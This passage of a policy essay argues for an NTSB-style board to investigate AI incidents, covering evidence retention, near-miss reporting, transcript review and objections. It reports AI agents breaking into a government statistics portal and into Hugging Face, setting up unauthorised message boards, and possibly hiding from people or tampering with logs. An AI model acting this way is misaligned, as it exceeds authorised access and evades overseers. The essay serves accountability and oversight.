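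The rules would also have to set how long companies keep the records. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the cockpit recorder kept only two hours of sound and had recorded over the event before anyone switched it off. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) proposes that investigators collect AI evidence in order of how quickly it disappears. It also notes that investigators can draw different conclusions from the same incident depending on whether they can look inside the model or only observe it from outside. Developers should have to keep the model itself in a state that investigators can test, just as aircraft operators have to preserve the wreckage.

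An AI counterpart to the cockpit voice recorder would be simpler to build but less popular. Developers would have to record who approved a test, who received each alarm, and who decided to continue and why. Fear of lawsuits discourages people from making these records, so a rule would have to require them.

### Near misses and people who report them

A board also has to hear about incidents. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by Services Australia, a government agency, and the company discovered the break-in in August. Johnson reports that the Australian prime minister said OpenAI had notified his government only on 10 September, in a message to a general inbox.

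Existing US laws would not reliably bring such cases to an investigator, because California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires deaths, injuries or enormous losses. Voluntary databases do not solve this problem, because they use different definitions and reporting methods, according to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025). A better rule would cover any agent that gains access its operators did not intend, or tampers with logs or monitoring, whether or not it harms anyone. Companies should also report how many test runs they carried out, so that outsiders can judge how often incidents happen.

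A 1974 crash taught people in aviation the value of learning from near misses. That December, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had almost hit the same mountain after misunderstanding the same kind of instruction. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report such mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. AI labs could benefit from a similar system. OpenAI's researchers told METR that its models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and agents from other companies have done so too. A shared reporting system could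 have warned every lab to look for these boards.

People who speak to investigators also need protection. California's SB 53 prohibits large developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, but someone who reports a near miss may not be protected. A subpoena can help, because a nervous employee can say the law required them to talk. Investigators can also subpoena people who have left, such as the remote operator at Cruise who never gave an interview.

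### Reading the evidence

AI agents did most of METR's reading and produced more than a thousand pages of their own. They ran on a model that had taken part in the attack. A public board could avoid relying on such a model by using models from several other developers, including some it runs on its own computers, and comparing their answers.

Human readers could then check a sample. If they read 300 transcripts chosen at random and found no agent trying to hide from people, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all the transcripts contained one. A transcript of a million tokens, which is shorter than many in the Hugging Face case, is roughly 750,000 words and would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 300 of that length would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. A board with a few dozen analysts could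 do that in several months, but three visitors could not do it in six days. In practice, the analysts would probably read random excerpts and every passage on which the models disagreed.

### Objections to a board

AI companies have good reasons to worry that an investigation board could leak their secrets. It would hold descriptions of unpatched weaknesses and of how the most capable models work, and spies would try to steal them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, although it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. The board could reduce the risk by leaving the model on the developer's computers and having investigators control the tests there. The NTSB already decides which of a company's secrets it needs to publish. The need to protect secrets is also not a reason to let a company choose which questions investigators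 ask.

It is also unclear what standard investigators would apply. The NTSB can compare a pilot's actions with a detailed manual, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes responses to AI incidents as "fragmented and sometimes improvised". A board could start with each company's own rules, as the NTSB did with Uber's ban on phones. Waiting for the industry to agree on standards first would be a mistake, because investigations are one of the main ways to learn which standards would help.

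Industry influence is harder to deal with. The NTSB relies on the companies it investigates for technical help, and the Arnolt Center's *Fly By* reports that this has led people to question its independence. AI expertise is even more concentrated, and many investigators would have worked at a frontier lab or hope to. The NTSB keeps companies out of its analysis and can punish those that break its rules. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from the Alaska Airlines investigation after the company discussed the case with reporters. An AI board would need the same rules, and probably a waiting period before its staff could join a company they had investigated. Even with some industry influence, the board would be more independent than investigators who need a company's invitation.

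Jackson and Ford pointed out that these incidents have to be understood fast enough to prevent the next one. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry first. The NTSB already publishes preliminary reports, usually within about a month, and can issue urgent recommendations before it determines a cause. The Cyber Safety Review Board finished its Microsoft review in under eight months. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July but did not publish its technical report until 26 August. If a board had issued a timeline 30 days after the disclosure, it would have come out six days before that report.

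The most difficult objection is that a board that assigns no blame could help companies avoid blame. If Congress copied the rule that keeps NTSB reports out of damages suits, a victim could not show a jury the board's conclusion that a lab had been careless. But the NTSB's factual reports can still be used in court, and for AI incidents such reports would include the logs and the timeline. Congress could also prevent anyone from using an employee's statement against that employee while leaving the company's own records open to courts and regulators.

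However, a board could interfere with other inquiries. NTSB investigations take priority over those of other federal agencies, according to the reference site PolicyRisk, but the FBI can take over if an accident looks like a deliberate crime. Breaking into a computer system is normally a crime, but it is unclear how that exception would apply if an AI agent broke in without any person intending it. Congress would have to settle this in advance, or prosecutors and safety investigators could compete for the same witnesses. The NTSB's priority does not apply to the states, so if an AI board had followed the same rule, California could still have gone ahead with its suit against OpenAI.
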